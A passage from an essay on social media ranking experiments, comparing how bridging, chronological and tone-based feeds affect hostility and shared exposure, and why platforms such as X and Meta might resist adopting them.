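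A lasting default matters because many people never change their default settings. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return users to the recommended feed at the next visit. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them.

The experiment on X suggests that opting out will have modest political effects for people who have had recommendations for years, because they will keep following the accounts they found that way. New users might benefit more, since they could choose accounts to follow before an algorithm influenced their choices.

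### Less hostility is not the same as more in common

None of these experiments measured shared exposure. They tested whether people became less hostile, formed more accurate beliefs or used a platform less, and any of these could change without people seeing more of the same content. Two people could both have calmer feeds with no posts in common. If a whole country saw the same inflammatory post, shared exposure would increase, and hostility probably would too.

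Bridging selects posts that both sides would approve of, but it doesn't ensure that both sides see the same posts. Diverse Approval came closest to doing so, since it drew posts from one pool for all users and ignored their individual tastes. Its designers describe such content as a form of common experience, but how much two people shared would depend on the size of the pool. Suppose Maria and Tom each get eight posts drawn evenly from a pool of 200. They would have 8²/200 = 0.32 posts in common on average, or about one post every three visits. If the ranker gave everyone the same eight posts, they would share all eight, and the posts would be just as acceptable to both sides.

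The other rankers give even less assurance of shared exposure. Add News matches stories to each user's recent feed, so a football fan and a gardener would probably get different ones. The two tone-based rankers reorder a list that the platform has already personalised.

Chronological feeds could reduce how many posts people see in common. Suppose Maria and Tom each follow 200 accounts, ten of which are the same, and all the accounts post equally often. If both open the app at the same moment, about 2.5 of the 50 newest posts will be in both feeds. If Tom looks a few hours later, there may be none. An algorithm that recommends posts from outside their networks could show them both the same popular post. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demotes posts from traditional media, which Sunstein valued as a source of common ground. Removing the algorithm would undo that demotion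 for anyone who follows those outlets, so the overall effect on shared exposure is uncertain.

Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that appeared in participants' feeds and plan to release an anonymised version of the data. Researchers may be able to use it to calculate fragmentation for each ranker and the control group, and compare the results with the effects on time spent and polarisation.

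### Why a platform might still say no

One reason companies haven't made some of these changes, even those that seem to reduce engagement very little, is that an average loss too small for an experiment to detect can still be a lot of money. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to the time people spend on its platform. The combined estimate from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge can't rule out a loss of nearly 5%, which would be close to $500 million a year. The company would bear that loss, while most of the benefit of a less hostile country would go to people who aren't its customers or to its competitors' users.

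The Facebook result gives Meta a more direct reason to refuse, since four of the five rankers appeared to reduce time spent there. A company might also worry about people's worse experiences. Six months is long enough for the novelty to wear off, but slightly less satisfied users could gradually leave over several years, especially if a rival keeps its old ranking.

X is harder to explain, because several of the rankers seemed to increase the time people spent there. The company may not know this, or may doubt that a result from volunteers on desktop computers would hold for everyone. It may also have other goals. Gauthier and colleagues note that platform owners can have different objectives, which need not include social harmony or maximum engagement.

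Ranking for bridging also carries a political risk. A platform that ranks for engagement can say that it gives people what they respond to, but one that ranks for bridging has to defend its choice of which posts count as constructive. Politicians whose posts lose reach will probably accuse it of bias. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to change people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it. Ranking for shared exposure would invite similar complaints.

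Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary if alternative algorithms threaten the platforms' business model. The Australian law won't make platforms adopt such algorithms, since it lets people avoid recommendations but doesn't require the recommendations to serve any social goal.

Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are trying to avoid needing the large platforms' consent. Their project GreenEarth is building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps, where users can choose feeds made by outsiders. A feed designed to reduce hostility could help each person who signs up, but shared exposure depends much more on how many people join. If 10% of users chose a feed that showed everyone the same few stories, only about 1% of randomly chosen pairs of users would both have that feed.
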